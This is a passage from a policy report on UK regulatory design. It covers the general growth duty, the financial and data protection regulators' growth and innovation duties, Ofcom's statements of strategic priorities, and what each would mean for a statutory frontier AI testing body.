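| Testing a model that a developer volunteers | Probably not | The body imposes nothing and checks no rule |
| Basic research on AI safety | Probably not | Same reason |
| Advising ministers on risks | Probably not | The advice is for the government, not for people carrying out an activity |
| Awarding research grants | Probably not | The government treats most schemes that regulators run for it as administrative |
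| Publishing safety standards or guidance for developers | Yes | The definition names both, even if nobody has to follow them |
| Requiring a developer to hand over a model | Yes | It imposes a requirement |
| Testing a model to see whether its developer has met a legal duty | Yes | It relates to securing compliance |
| Suing or prosecuting a developer | No | The Act excludes court proceedings |

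Most of what AISI does now would therefore fall outside the duty, but new legislation could change that even if no one considered growth when drafting it. Burnham has asked AISI to publish details of proposed international standards, and if an Act made setting standards one of its functions, the duty would cover that work. A model test that could be exempt when the developer volunteered for it could also count as regulatory if the body ran it to check compliance with the law.

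Even then, the duty would not apply until a minister named the function in an order and both Houses approved the order. Keeping AISI inside a department would make no difference, because the definition includes functions that the Crown exercises, and existing orders already cover some ministerial functions.

If ministers applied the duty in its present form, the direct effect would probably be small. Before demanding a model, the body would have to consider growth and whether it needed to act, and keep a record. A sensible body would do most of this anyway. It could also cite the government's definition of growth to support its case, since a serious AI accident could damage the economy for years.

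Whether action is needed could still be disputed, because testers often look for a danger before anyone knows whether it exists. A developer might say that a demand for access to its model was unnecessary when nobody had evidence of a problem. The Act requires so little that the developer would have a weak case in court, but it could cite the duty in correspondence to resist or delay the demand.

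Two passages in the 2024 guidance would suit a frontier AI body badly. Ministers suggested that regulators support innovation by "regulating the application of a technology rather than the technology itself". A body that examines general-purpose models before anyone has decided how to use them does the opposite. Ministers also listed publicising a company's failure to comply, where it harms public confidence, among the actions that can be particularly damaging to growth. A regulator with fines and licences needs publicity less than a body whose main power is to publish what it finds. The AI body could lawfully depart from both passages if it gave reasons, but a director who wanted to avoid trouble with ministers might find it easier to comply.

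The proposed bill would give ministers a statutory power to issue steers. A minister could use it to define what growth means for an AI body, perhaps as the number of AI products reaching the British market. Carr notes that it is not yet clear whether the steers would be limited to growth.

There is some precedent for not applying the growth duty to a body whose credibility depends on its independence from government. When Parliament was considering the Deregulation Bill, critics worried that the duty could harm the Equality and Human Rights Commission's international standing as an independent human rights institution. The National Audit Office does not list the commission among the regulators subject to the duty. This is consistent with the critics' concern, but the list includes no reasons for omissions.

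The Act does not protect the commission from being brought under the growth duty. Section 109 exempts only devolved functions, so a future minister could propose an order to add the commission, or an AI body, at any time. Parliament could prevent this for an AI body with one sentence in its founding Act, saying that no order under section 109 may specify its functions. Parliament could instead specify that the duty applies to the body's demands on developers but not to its research, which would avoid the kind of dispute that eight regulators are still having with the business department.

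## What happens when growth or innovation is written into a regulator's own Act?

When Parliament writes growth or innovation into a regulator's own Act, it can choose wording that suits that regulator's job, whereas the general growth duty uses the same wording for Ofsted and the nuclear regulator. It can also decide which objectives take priority and require reports. Parliament did this for the two main financial regulators in 2023 and for the data protection regulator in 2025. The financial regulators have to advance growth as far as their main objectives allow, while the data protection regulator only has to consider innovation.

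### The financial regulators' secondary objective

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat their customers and how markets work. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, tries to keep banks and insurers from collapsing. In 2013 they replaced the Financial Services Authority, which had to consider the UK's competitive position. The Treasury had in 2010 blamed the regulatory failure before the financial crisis partly on excessive concern for competitiveness. Parliament did not pass the duty on to the new regulators, but in 2023 it gave them a stronger one.

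Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023*, each regulator must, "so far as reasonably possible", act in a way that advances a competitiveness and growth objective. The objective is to facilitate the international competitiveness of the UK economy, particularly its financial services, and the economy's growth in the medium to long term. The duty took effect on 29 August 2023, with several conditions:

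- It is secondary to the regulators' main objectives, such as protecting consumers or keeping banks sound.
- It covers rules, general guidance and general policies. According to the FCA's *Our secondary objective*, it does not apply to decisions about authorising, supervising or punishing an individual firm.
- It is "subject to aligning with relevant international standards", such as the Basel standards on how much capital banks should have.
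- It concerns the whole economy over several years. The FCA does not think it has to promote short-term growth, or to enlarge the financial sector where that could harm the wider economy later.

Suppose the PRA can collect the same information about banks' loans in two ways, and one costs the banks half as much. Under a duty to have regard to growth, it could consider the cost and still choose the more expensive way, whereas under the secondary objective it would need a good reason to do so. But if the cheaper way would make a failing bank harder to spot, the main objective would rule it out. The secondary objective therefore has the most effect when two options protect people equally well. Real options rarely offer exactly equal protection, so the regulator must often judge whether a small loss of protection matters.

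The Act also required two reports from each regulator, covering roughly the first two years. Each regulator had to explain how it had built the objective into its decisions and how its rules and guidance advanced the objective. The Treasury had to lay the reports before Parliament. These requirements are firmer than the reporting power for the general growth duty, which has not been used.

### What the regulators say has changed

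Both regulators report a lot of activity. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee publishes FCA and PRA correspondence* (2026) summarises their latest letters to Parliament. The FCA listed new rules for companies that sell shares to the public, looser mortgage affordability rules and a service in which firms can test AI products. It also said it had cut the cost of reporting to it by more than £16 million a year.

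In the PRA's letter, Woods (2026), then its chief executive, wrote that the average time to approve a senior manager had fallen from 62 days to 28 in about a year. According to the letter, lighter reporting should save banks around £26 million a year, and more than 65 of roughly 80 eligible small lenders had opted into a simpler set of rules, most of which start in 2027.

The PRA was also cutting about 140 posts, just under 10% of its workforce, and moving its formal internal reviews of each firm to a two-year cycle. Woods presented these changes as ways to work more efficiently, and they may be. But the PRA will also have fewer staff and will formally review each bank less often, and we may not know whether that matters until there is a downturn.

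It is hard to know how much of this the objective caused. The PRA began work on simpler rules for small lenders in 2021, and a government-commissioned review proposed changes to the listing rules that year. In December 2024 the prime minister wrote to regulators to ask what they would do for growth. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which has separate objectives, made perhaps the most important change in Woods's letter, cutting the benchmark for banks' core capital from 14% to 13% of their risk-weighted assets.

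The regulators' own records do not settle the question either. In the FCA's log for 2025/26, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective*, staff linked the rules and guidance they had made to the growth objective. In one entry, they credited a set of rules with helping the UK to remain an "attractive, well-regulated place for firms to operate and invest", but the same could be true of almost any competent rule.

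There is better evidence that the objective changed how the PRA works internally. The Bank of England's *IEO evaluation of the PRA's approach to the secondary competitiveness and growth* (2024), by the Bank's in-house evaluators, made nine recommendations, including making sure that staff consistently understood the objective and what they had to do to support it. The PRA accepted the recommendations, and has since added and dropped measures of its performance and started research on how its rules affect growth. Woods conceded that the link between regulating banks and insurers and growth in the wider economy "is not yet fully understood", so a regulator can follow the duty conscientiously without knowing whether its decisions have helped.

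### The Lords committee and the new bill

In *Growing pains* (June 2025), the Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee called for "clarity and culture change". It wanted supervisors to use more judgement and be less averse to risk. It recommended that the PRA consider whether purely domestic lenders needed the full Basel rules, and explore a formal staff exchange scheme with the firms it supervised. It also wanted a comprehensive review of how the regulators measured their progress, and research on how they compared with regulators abroad.

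Woods replied that the report had not captured the full breadth of the PRA's reforms. The PRA made many of its rules more proportionate, but it declined to set up a large exchange scheme because supervisors might become too close to the industry or learn firms' secrets. A secondary objective ought to work this way, since the PRA adopted the growth ideas it thought safe and could justify refusing the rest.

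A&O Shearman's *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report on growth* (2025) reports that the committee was not satisfied with the government's answer. GlobalCapital's *FCA and PRA’s growth objective is not fit for purpose* (2025), a trade press opinion piece, went further and urged ministers to clarify the objective or scrap it. Firms also still complain. In a July 2026 debate, reported in Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), a peer who works for the insurance broker Marsh cited a survey of firms in the London insurance market. Nearly nine in ten said that slow approvals of senior managers seriously harmed their operations.

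That bill would make the growth reports annual and shorten the legal deadlines for approving firms and senior managers. It had passed the Lords and reached the Commons by late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

The deadlines may influence regulators more than the objective does, because anyone can check whether a regulator has met them. But they have the weakness Holmstrom and Milgrom identified, since a manager can measure speed much more easily than thoroughness. In the Treasury's consultation, 97% of those who answered supported shorter deadlines, and only one respondent objected that regulators would put speed first. However, most of the 43 respondents were financial firms or their trade bodies.

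The bill would also change when the financial regulators have to consider many other matters. They must currently have regard to eight regulatory principles, the Treasury's letters of recommendations and several other documents, and write down their analysis of each one whenever they make rules or set general policy. HM Treasury's *Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy* (2026) explains that ministers find this slow and the paperwork too detailed to be useful. Under the bill, the regulators would consider these matters when they write a strategy, at least every five years, and no longer in day-to-day decisions.

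Of those who answered the Treasury's question about this, 38% were in favour, 35% broadly in favour with concerns and 26% against. Critics thought Parliament and the public would find everyday decisions harder to scrutinise, and some charities feared weaker consumer protection. The Treasury replied that the objectives themselves, including the FCA's duty to protect consumers, would still apply to every decision, and that a few strategic documents would be easier to scrutinise than many small ones.

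The Treasury's answer is reasonable on consumer protection, but growth is also an objective, so under the bill a regulator writing a rule would still have to advance growth where it could. Its principle about climate and environmental targets, by contrast, would matter mainly when it wrote its strategy. A peer raised this concern about the climate in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*. In June the Lords committee also warned that the bill could make the regulators' accountability to Parliament redundant, according to Professional Adviser's *Lords warns financial services bill could weaken regulators' accountability* (2026).

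Ministers plan to remove a long list of the financial regulators' duties to have regard, because officials spent time documenting points that few people read about. That is a reason to include few such duties in an AI Act.

### The data protection regulator's duties

The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law against companies, charities and public bodies. Section 91 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* set out the commissioner's purposes in a new way, and the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) calls this a "strategic framework". The commissioner previously had many tasks and no single main objective, so the framework did not replace anything as strict as a ranking of safety over growth.

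The commissioner's principal objective is to secure "an appropriate level of protection for personal data" and to promote public trust in the use of that data. In securing that protection, the commissioner must have regard to the interests of the people the data is about, the organisations that use it and the general public.

The Act then lists matters that the commissioner must have regard to where they seem relevant: the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, the fight against crime, public and national security, and children's need for specific protection. VinciWorks' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act coming into force* (2025), a guide for companies, calls these "secondary duties", but they are weaker than the financial regulators' secondary objective.

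In Parliament, critics worried that the list would distract the commissioner from protecting people, and that companies wanting to use personal data more freely would cite innovation against any strict decision. Ministers replied that protection was in the principal objective and innovation was not. They were right about the order of the duties, but the principal objective already includes the interests of organisations that use data, so a company can argue that a rule is too strict without citing innovation. Labour dropped an earlier Conservative plan to let ministers issue a statement of priorities for the commissioner, which removed one of the main threats to the regulator's independence.

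The commissioner must publish a strategy explaining how the office will meet these duties and the general growth duty, which also applies to the office. The annual report to Parliament must review what the commissioner has done to meet them. The Act also requires the commissioner to consult other regulators about how data protection work may affect growth, innovation and competition.

These duties took effect on 20 August 2025, and there is little public evidence yet that they have changed a decision. The office released its best-known help for business, the free tool for writing privacy notices, a year earlier. Its sandbox, in which companies try out new uses of data with the regulator's advice, is older than that. The commissioner was evidently willing to support innovation before the Act mentioned it, so the new wording may change little, though a future commissioner who was less willing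 would have to explain why.

### When growth and protection conflict

The table compares what the two designs require.

| | Financial regulators | Data protection regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on growth or innovation | Advance growth so far as reasonably possible | Consider innovation where relevant |
| If it conflicts with protection | Protection comes first | The regulator weighs innovation and may set it aside |
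| If two options protect equally well | Choose the one that is better for growth, unless there is a good reason not to | Choose either, after considering innovation |
| Decisions covered | Rules, general guidance and general policies | All data protection work, including individual cases |
| What the regulator must publish | Two reports on the objective, becoming annual under the bill | A strategy, and a review in each annual report |

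The financial regulators have the stronger duty and the clearer ranking. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes speech on the role of research in prudential regulation* (2026) reports that David Bailey, a PRA director, treated financial stability as a limit on the growth objective. But the ranking depends on how much protection the main objective requires. The FCA, like the data protection regulator, must secure an "appropriate" degree of protection, in its case for consumers. It can therefore loosen a mortgage rule and decide that the remaining protection is appropriate, without having to acknowledge that growth and protection conflicted.

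This flexibility is useful because a regulator that had to prevent every bad loan would allow very few loans. But it also means the level of protection can change with ministers' mood, even if the ranking of the regulator's objectives stays the same. If an AI Act told a body to secure an "appropriate" level of safety, its managers could likewise accept more risk. An objective to reduce specified serious risks would make this harder, though somebody would still have to decide how far to reduce them.

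If a regulator's annual report on growth does not also cover what the regulator gave up to support it, parliamentary committees will tend to ask why it has not done more for growth. The amendment paper in UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* records that, during the debate on the bill, the peers who wanted fuller growth reports asked for figures on the cost of new rules. The minister thought their demands too prescriptive. A balanced report would also have to estimate the harm that rules had prevented, which is much harder to count.

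### Writing rules and testing models

A regulator that writes rules can often help an industry without lowering its standards. It can remove a form, give firms longer to comply or replace a complicated rule with a simple one that works as well. Most of the measures Woods listed are intended to help in this way.

An institute that tests AI models has fewer such choices. It can support growth by testing on a developer's own computers, protecting commercial secrets and finishing quickly. But if its scientists find that a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, they can't replace that finding with an equally accurate one that is better for growth.

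Parliament would therefore have to be careful about which design it copied. If it gave AISI the financial regulators' objective with the same limits, growth would affect the institute's general policies, such as how long it normally spends on a test before a release, but not its decisions about individual models. The data protection design uses a weaker verb but covers individual cases, so a developer could ask the institute to consider innovation before each test and each publication. Because the institute's work is mostly about individual models, the weaker duty could hinder it more.

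The condition about international standards would not transfer well to an AI body either. Some peers wanted to loosen it for finance, so that the regulators would only have to consider the standards. The minister refused because he thought alignment with them was central to London's reputation, but he added that no standard overrides the regulators' objectives. The Basel standards are detailed and decades old, while those for frontier AI are still only proposals, so the condition would restrain an AI body very little until countries agree on them.

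The same debate produced a precedent for leaving growth out. Peers proposed extending the competitiveness and growth objective to the Bank of England's supervision of clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and pay if one side fails. The minister refused, arguing that these firms have a unique role in managing risk and that their value depends on reliability. The Bank does have a narrower secondary objective to facilitate innovation in clearing houses' services, and the Treasury has asked it by letter to consider growth.

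There is a similar case for leaving out a frontier AI tester, because other people rely on its findings to judge risks they cannot check themselves. The comparison has limits, since a clearing house's failure could spread through the financial system within days, while a danger missed by an institute would cause harm only if nobody else caught it. But the government, which wants growth to be central to regulators' work, has already accepted that reliability should matter more than growth in some of that work.

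## How does Ofcom's statement of strategic priorities work?

Ministers can sometimes ask a regulator to emphasise growth, or anything else, without changing its objectives. For example, they can send the communications regulator Ofcom a statement of strategic priorities, which Ofcom must consider when it makes decisions but does not have to follow. Parliament created this power for telecoms, radio spectrum and post in 2017, and for online safety in 2023.

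The online safety version is the more useful model for an AI body. Under the Online Safety Act, social media companies, search engines and pornography sites must protect users from illegal content and children from other harmful content, and Ofcom enforces the rules. The Act gives ministers both a mild form of control, the statement of strategic priorities, and a strong one, the power to order Ofcom to change its codes of practice.

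### From draft to duty

Sections 172 and 173 of the Act, in the part headed *Secretary of State's functions in relation to regulated services*, set out how ministers make a statement. Ofcom's duties are in section 92 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. The process has seven steps:

1. The secretary of state drafts a statement of the government's strategic priorities for online safety, which may include particular outcomes the government wants.
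2. The minister consults Ofcom, which gets at least 40 days to respond, and anyone else the minister thinks appropriate.
3. The minister makes whatever changes seem necessary after the consultation and lays the draft before Parliament.
4. Either House can block the draft by voting against it within 40 days, not counting long breaks. If neither does, the minister can designate the statement, which brings it into effect.
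5. Ofcom must have regard to the statement whenever it carries out its online safety functions.
6. Within 40 days of the designation, unless the minister allows longer, Ofcom must publish a written explanation of what it proposes to do in response.
7. Every year, Ofcom must publish a review of what it has done as a result.

The minister controls most of this process. Ofcom can object to a draft, but the minister decides which changes are necessary. Parliament can reject a statement but not amend it, and if nobody arranges a vote, the statement goes through. The minister also has a lot of choice about whom to consult. For the 2025 statement the government approached a selected group and received 21 responses, according to DSIT's *Government response to draft Statement of Strategic Priorities for online safety* (2025). (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.)

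The Heathrow case showed that a duty to have regard has little force in court. The written reply and the annual reviews strengthen the duty somewhat, because Ofcom has to commit itself publicly and others can later check what it did. Ministers never used their power to require reports on the growth duty, but Parliament wrote the reporting on strategic priorities into the Act.

Ministers cannot amend a statement for five years after designating it unless there has been a general election, the government's policy on online safety has changed significantly, or they consider that the statement conflicts with Ofcom's general duties. These exceptions weaken the limit. Britain holds a general election at least roughly every five years, so each new government can revise the statement, and any government can meet the second exception by significantly changing its own policy.

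The procedure probably restrains ministers more than the five-year rule does, because every revision has to go through all the steps again. Peter Kyle published his draft on 20 November 2024 and designated the final statement on 2 July 2025, more than seven months later. In February 2025, he took ten days to rename AISI and change its priorities.

### The telecoms statements of 2019 and 2026

The Digital Economy Act 2017 added almost identical rules to the Communications Act 2003, as DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Statement of Strategic Priorities for telecommunications* (2026) describes. Ministers made the first telecoms statement in 2019, based on a government review from the year before. They wanted fast full-fibre broadband across the country and stable, long-term regulation to encourage companies to invest in it. They also wanted competitors to have easy access to the ducts and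 poles of Openreach, the BT subsidiary that runs most of the network. Some priorities were quite specific. For example, ministers expected Ofcom to review Royal Mail's contingency plans if Ofcom was not satisfied that the company was planning and investing properly.

Much of this happened. In 2021 Ofcom introduced a ten-year framework for regulating broadband networks, and it has kept Openreach's ducts and poles open to competitors. Dawes (2026), Ofcom's chief executive, reported that full fibre reached 82% of homes by January 2026, up from 6% in 2018. But Ofcom had announced in 2016 that it would make Openreach open up its ducts and poles, so in 2019 ministers were partly endorsing what the regulator already planned.

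The 2019 statement then stayed in force for more than six years. The department admitted that the statement had become outdated, but Ofcom still had a legal duty to consider it until ministers replaced it. The trade body techUK called the replacement a "necessary refresh" in *DSIT publishes Statement of Strategic Priorities for telecoms and spectrum* (2026). The law limits how soon ministers can revise a statement but does not require them to review an old one, so a regulator can still have to consider the priorities of a government that lost power long ago.

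Ministers designated the new telecoms statement on 27 April 2026. The titles of its five priorities all include the word "growth", as in "supporting growth through resilient and sustainable postal services". DSIT's *Statement of Strategic Priorities for telecommunications* (2026) describes driving economic growth as the government's "key mission" in its introduction. Ministers could therefore make growth the theme of their instructions to Ofcom without asking Parliament to change Ofcom's objectives, though Ofcom was already subject to the general growth duty.

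Ofcom's main duty, to further the interests of citizens and consumers, stayed the same, and Dawes wrote in her reply that Ofcom would continue to put it first. Most of the work she listed was already under way or finished, such as an auction of radio spectrum in October 2025. The newer plans included a response to ministers' request for better reporting on mobile coverage. Dawes promised proposals by the end of 2026 on how Ofcom would report it along roads and railways.

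The department did not prepare a full impact assessment for the new statement, because any regulatory decisions that followed would be Ofcom's. That is correct in law, but it means that ministers gave Ofcom five priorities without estimating what any of them might cost or achieve.

### What ministers asked for on online safety

Kyle presented himself as the first secretary of state to use the online safety power (Computer Weekly (2024)). In the final version, DSIT's *Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety* (2025), he set five priorities:

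- Safety by design, which means building protections into a service from the start instead of relying on removing harmful material later.
- Transparency and accountability, so that platforms are open about harm and take responsibility for preventing it.
- Agile regulation, which includes monitoring and tackling new harms such as AI-generated content.
- Inclusivity and resilience, including people's ability to cope with disinformation.
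- Technology and innovation, which Lewis Silkin's *UK Government lays Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety* (2025) summarises as fostering new safety technologies to protect users and "drive growth".

Under these headings, ministers asked for effective age checks, attention to small services that pose serious risks, and respectful treatment of parents who ask a company about the online activity of a child who has died. Even this statement about safety mentions growth, though only in connection with safety technology.

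Ministers do not appear to have revised this statement. In June 2026 Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as science secretary, cited both it and the new telecoms statement when she wrote to Ofcom's chair about setting growth goals for the year (Kendall (2026), *Ofcom growth goals*). Four days later she told Ofcom about a planned ban on social media for children (Kendall (2026), *June progress statement*). The plan was surely a significant change in online safety policy, so she could have revised the statement early. But a new statement would have taken months and would not have created a ban.

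### Did Ofcom do anything differently?

Ofcom replied to the online safety statement on 25 July 2025, well within the 40-day deadline. It confirmed that its work aligned with ministers' priorities in areas such as safety by design and transparency, and named topics that needed further discussion, including the risks of emerging technologies (MLex's *UK online platforms get Ofcom’s response to government safety priorities* (2025)).

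The Online Safety Act Network works with more than 70 charities, campaigners and academics. Its *Response to Ofcom Plan of Work 2026/7*, written in February 2026 about Ofcom's draft plan, called Ofcom's reply "a fairly thin collation of things that the regulator was already doing". On safety by design, for instance, Ofcom had offered a recently created network for research on children and a promise to get better at using data.

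The network also searched the draft plan for signs of the statement. It found 17 mentions of "growth" and none of "safety by design", the first of Kyle's priorities. Ofcom's leaders had told a meeting in January that the statement informed everything they did and that the plan was not meant to cover everything. The count is also a little unfair, because the plan covers telecoms and post too, where growth is a more natural theme. But if the statement had changed how Ofcom divided its staff and money, one would expect to see that in an annual plan.

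Ofcom published its first annual review of the statement in July 2026, in *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). Ofcom linked its work to ministers' priorities with phrases such as "in line with" and "this relates to". These phrases do not mean that the statement caused the work, and the dates suggest that in several cases it did not.

| Work that Ofcom linked to the statement | When it happened | Could the statement have caused it? |
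|---|---|---|
| Three-year strategy on media literacy (people's ability to use and understand media) | October 2024 | No, because Kyle published his first draft a month later |
| Codes on protecting children online | Finished in April 2025 | Unlikely, as Ofcom had to write them anyway |
| Investigation of an online suicide forum | Opened in April 2025 | Possibly, since the draft was public, but the Act already covered it |
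| Team to bring together data and intelligence | Set up by March 2026 | Possibly, though Ofcom said in July 2025 that it was already building this capability |
| Investigation of X over sexual deepfakes made with its Grok chatbot | Opened in January 2026 | Unlikely, as the images may have been illegal |

When Ofcom's plans match the statement, the dates are an imperfect test of who influenced whom. Ofcom saw the draft early, so it could have adjusted its plans before the statement took effect. Ministers also consult Ofcom while they write the statement, and may choose priorities that they know it is already pursuing.

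Even so, there is no published example of Ofcom changing a decision because of the online safety statement. One reason may be that Ofcom had little spare capacity. Its head of online safety explained that his group was simultaneously getting companies to comply with the Act, bringing the rest of the Act into operation and preparing for new legislation (Griffiths, 2026, *Making life safer online*). Ministers can ask a regulator in this position to change its emphasis, but most of its work is compulsory.

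Ministers also kept using other channels, as section 172 expressly allows. In October 2025, less than four months after Kyle designated the statement, Kendall wrote to Dawes that Ofcom must implement the whole Act "as quickly as possible" (Kendall (2025), in *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act*). In July 2026 ministers met Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, to discuss their priorities for the coming months. His two-page follow-up letter, which did not mention the statement, described how Ofcom would become faster and "prioritise ruthlessly" (Cheshire (2026)).

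### The power to change a code

Ministers have a much stronger power over Ofcom's codes of practice, which describe steps that companies can take to comply with the Act. A company that follows the relevant code counts as having met its duty. Part 3 of the Act, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, requires Ofcom to submit each draft code to the secretary of state, who must either send it to Parliament or direct Ofcom to change it. Ofcom must obey such a direction.

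The government originally wanted this power to be very broad. The draft bill of 2021 would have let a minister order changes to ensure that a code "reflects Government policy". The bill that ministers introduced in 2022 replaced this wording with "for reasons of public policy". In *The role of the state*, the charity Carnegie UK thought it unclear what difference this made in practice. Either phrase could have covered almost any instruction from a minister.

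In an April 2023 briefing for peers, Carnegie UK (2023) called the codes "the fulcrum of the regulatory regime" and wanted Parliament to remove the power. Two months later, in a table of all the ministerial powers in the bill, Carnegie UK (2023) accepted that many were minor or necessary and said that only a couple should go. In July, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023) argued in *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill* that ministers of any party should stay out of decisions about regulating speech, and that directions on day-to-day matters would threaten Ofcom's independence.

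Parliament kept the power but narrowed it. Under section 44 of the Act, a minister can direct Ofcom to change a code so that the UK complies with an international obligation. Otherwise, for most codes, the minister needs "exceptional reasons" relating to national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government. The codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse have their own, slightly wider grounds. A minister cannot direct a change only because they think a code would cost companies too much or slow economic growth.

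The Act also lets ministers issue guidance to Ofcom and give it certain orders when there is a threat to the public. The table compares these powers with the statement.

| Power | What ministers can do | What Ofcom must do | Parliament's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of strategic priorities | Set priorities for all online safety work | Consider it, reply in writing and publish a yearly review | Either House can block it |
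| Guidance | Advise Ofcom on how to carry out its functions | Consider it | Ministers must show it to Parliament, but there is no vote |
| Direction on a code | Order changes to a draft on the listed grounds | Obey | For most codes, both Houses must approve the changed version |
| Direction in special circumstances | When there is a threat to health, safety or national security, order Ofcom to prioritise certain media literacy aims or make platforms explain publicly how they are responding | Obey | No vote |

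Ministers must publish their reasons for using the last of these powers if the threat is to health or safety, but not if it is to national security.

There is no public sign that a minister has ever directed Ofcom to change an online safety code. DSIT's *Communications Act 2003* (2026), an annual account of how ministers have used their powers over Ofcom, lists Kyle's statement and two draft codes on protecting children in the year to 19 December 2025, but no direction. The power could still have influenced how Ofcom writes its codes, because Ofcom knows that every draft goes to a minister who might send it back. Outsiders would be unlikely to see that influence.

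Parliament's narrow list would protect a frontier AI body less than it protects Ofcom. Most of Ofcom's codes have little to do with national security, so ministers will rarely be able to use that ground. An AI body would spend much of its time testing whether models could help with weapons or cyber-attacks, and a minister could connect nearly all of that to national security. The word "exceptional" would then be the main limit on ministers, and judges tend to defer to them on security.

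### The statement that ministers never got for data protection

The last Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have given ministers a similar power over the Information Commissioner, who would have had to consider their statement of strategic priorities and reply in writing. The duty to consider the statement would not have applied when the commissioner was dealing with a particular person, case or investigation. The Online Safety Act has no such exception, so Ofcom has to consider ministers' priorities even when it investigates a single company.

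Critics of the plan worried about the regulator's independence. The commissioner investigates government departments as well as companies, and has to be willing to rule against the ministers who would have set the office's priorities. The plan also raised a concern about trade, because the European Commission has to consider whether Britain has an independent data protection regulator when it decides whether to keep allowing personal data to flow freely from the EU to Britain. The exception for individual cases partly answered the objection about independence, but a minister could still have encouraged the commissioner to focus on some industry instead of the public sector, without mentioning any case.

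The bill ran out of time when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Labour revived much of it in what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but left out the statement. Labour did not oppose such statements in general. Kyle published his draft priorities for Ofcom in November 2024, the month after his department introduced its data bill.

A frontier AI body could resemble either regulator. If it mostly tested American companies' models, it would be more like Ofcom, and ministers would have less personal interest in its findings. If it also checked the AI systems that departments buy for public services, it would sometimes have to tell ministers that their project was unsafe, and the case for keeping them from influencing its priorities would be much stronger.

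### Clarity for the regulator, or pressure on it?

The Online Safety Act leaves open much of the decision about which harms Ofcom should deal with first. Ofcom could put more of its staff on the largest platforms, which reach the most people, or on small sites where the content is worse. People who agree on the facts can disagree about this choice, so there is a good democratic argument for letting elected ministers express a view. A statement of strategic priorities makes them do so in public, after consulting, in a document that Parliament can reject. That is better than ministers speaking privately to Ofcom's chief executive, although they can still do so.

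Several groups liked the result. The children's rights charity 5Rights praised the government for setting an "unambiguous direction", but asked it to do more (5Rights' *UK Government sets unambiguous direction for a safer online world* (2025)). The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove images of child sexual abuse, welcomed the call for Ofcom to act with more urgency and was pleased that ministers had adopted some of its suggestions (IWF (2025)). Dawes thanked ministers for the "clarity and direction" of the telecoms statement.

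This is weaker support for the instrument than it seems. The campaigners wanted tougher regulation, and Kyle was asking for it. They might object if a minister used the next statement to tell Ofcom to regulate platforms less strictly. Dawes was writing to the minister whose department appoints Ofcom's chair, so she was unlikely to call the statement confusing.

The online safety statement also does not make very clear which aims come first. Its five headings are so broad that Ofcom could easily connect age checks, deepfakes, football abuse and advice for bereaved parents to them. A more useful statement would rank the aims or suggest what Ofcom could do less of. Ministers have a reason not to write one, because whoever lost out would complain.

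The argument against such statements is that even a mild legal duty can put strong pressure on a regulator in practice. A regulator that departs from the minister's priorities has to explain itself, in writing and every year, to a government that controls senior appointments and can propose changes to its powers. Its managers may find it easier to comply. The risk is greater where a regulator's subject is politically sensitive. Ministers used the 2025 statement to ask Ofcom to make people more resilient to disinformation, and a future government could define disinformation differently. The Act does not allow Ofcom to ignore its statutory duties in order to please a minister, but those duties leave plenty of room for judgement.

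There is no known case of Ofcom giving way to a statement against its better judgement. Outside critics have so far complained that Ofcom pays too little attention to the online safety statement. But that statement has been in force for less than a year and a half, under ministers who broadly agreed with Ofcom about the Act's purpose. Ofcom has yet to face the harder test of a government that wants something Ofcom thinks unwise.

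If AISI had been a statutory body with a similar arrangement in February 2025, Kyle could still have asked it to concentrate on security and stop working on bias. He would have had to consult the institute first, wait at least 40 days for its answer and give both Houses a chance to object. The institute would then have had to publish what it planned to do. It could have kept some bias tests if they served its statutory objective and it had good reasons, and Parliament would have known that it disagreed with the minister.

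## What would the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill let ministers require of regulators?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers issue a stronger version of the statement that Ofcom receives on online safety. Regulators would have to consider the government's cyber security priorities and try to achieve objectives that ministers set. If national security was at risk, ministers could give orders to some regulators. In October 2026 the government proposed adding powers over companies that develop AI models.

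The bill updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which require some digital businesses and organisations that run essential services, such as energy and water, to protect their computer systems. Twelve regulators enforce these rules, each in its own sector.

Ministers introduced the bill in November 2025. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 and sent it to the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The bill had still not become law at the end of November, when Burnham's office promised to pass it.

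The statement of priorities was in clauses 25 to 28 when ministers introduced the bill. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that peers were still using those numbers in late August, but the final Act's section numbers may differ because the government proposed new clauses in the Lords.

### A statement with objectives in it

The government's policy paper *Statement of strategic priorities* (2025) says the new power is needed because the 12 regulators have applied the rules inconsistently, which has left some sectors more exposed to attack than others. A statement would set out the government's priorities, who is responsible for what, and specific objectives for the regulators. The table compares it with the statement on online safety.

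| | Online safety statement | Cyber statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Ofcom | All 12 NIS regulators |
| What they must do | Have regard to it | Have regard to it, and seek to achieve the objectives in it |
| Time to comment on the draft | At least 40 days | At least 40 days |
| Parliament's role | Either House can block it | Either House can block it |
| How long before ministers can change it | Five years, with exceptions | Three years, with exceptions |
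| Who writes the annual report | Ofcom | The minister |

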